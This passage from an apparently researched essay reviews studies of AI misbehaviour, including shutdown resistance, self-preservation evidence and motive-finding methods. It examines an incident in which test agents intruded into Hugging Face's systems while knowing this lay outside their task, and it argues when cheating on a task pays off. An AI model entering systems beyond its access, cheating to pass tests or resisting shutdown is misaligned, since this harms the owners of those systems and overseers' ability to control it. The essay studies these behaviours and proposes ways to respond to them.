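Later studies have dealt with the complaint about missing controls better than with the others. The Google DeepMind researchers compared shutdown before and after the end of the task, the kind of comparison Summerfield and colleagues asked for. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour* studies how features of the environment affect what models do. It starts from the criticisms that innocent explanations often fit and that testers find bad behaviour by searching for it, so nobody knows how common it is in practice. *Model Incrimination* treats finding the motive as a separate problem from detecting the behaviour. Its researchers built six environments where models do something worrying, and start each investigation by generating hypotheses about the cause.

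The language used to describe AI systems has improved less. The report on Hugging Face calls agents excited and altruistic, and a critic could say this repeats the mistake of Washoe's admirers. But the report also counts how often agents gave each reason and quotes the reasoning behind many of its claims, so readers can replace "altruism" with "taking a risk that could help only other agents" and keep the finding.

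The largest remaining weakness is realism. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of behaviours and abilities that could lead to loss of control. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. No study did well on the last question. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which means that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations, and isn't an estimate of probability.

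Uuk and colleagues add that their sample probably contains too many striking positive results, because these attract more attention. They also think responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviours realistically. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it doesn't include the Hugging Face intrusion. That case is more realistic than the experiments, but it has no control condition. The best substitute for one may be to rebuild such incidents in simulation and vary the suspected causes one at a time.

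### Harm without a general aim for power

The intrusion harmed Hugging Face whatever the agents' motive was. One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot. A person can agree and still doubt that the agents had any general aim of gaining power.

A limited aim can lead to an intrusion on this scale when an agent has nothing to lose. The threshold for a bid for power also applies to cheating. If a failed attempt to cheat always means failing the task, an agent with a 90% chance of passing honestly does better by cheating only if cheating has more than a 90% chance of working. If the task is impossible to pass honestly, any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. An agent can reach this point without valuing power or wanting anything beyond a pass, as long as it cares too little about the people whose systems it enters.

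The Google DeepMind researchers' distinction between accidents and misalignment doesn't fit this case neatly. They define an accident as harm that neither the user nor the model intends, while a misaligned model pursues an agenda of its own. Many of the Hugging Face agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task and went ahead anyway, so it was more than a misunderstanding. But their main aim seems to have come from the test, so they didn't need an agenda that extended beyond it.

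Motive matters less for the first response to an incident than for preventing another. Someone who finds an agent in a system it shouldn't have entered can revoke its credentials, stop its runs and warn the people affected without knowing why it was there. If the agents wanted only to pass their tests, giving them solvable tasks and explaining the scoring should remove most of the incentive to do it again, though they would still need firmer limits for the next impossible task. If they wanted access in general, they would keep taking it even during solvable tasks, and better tests wouldn't help. OpenAI could check by running the agents on solvable tasks in a sealed copy of the same environment, leaving unneeded credentials within reach and counting how many agents take them.
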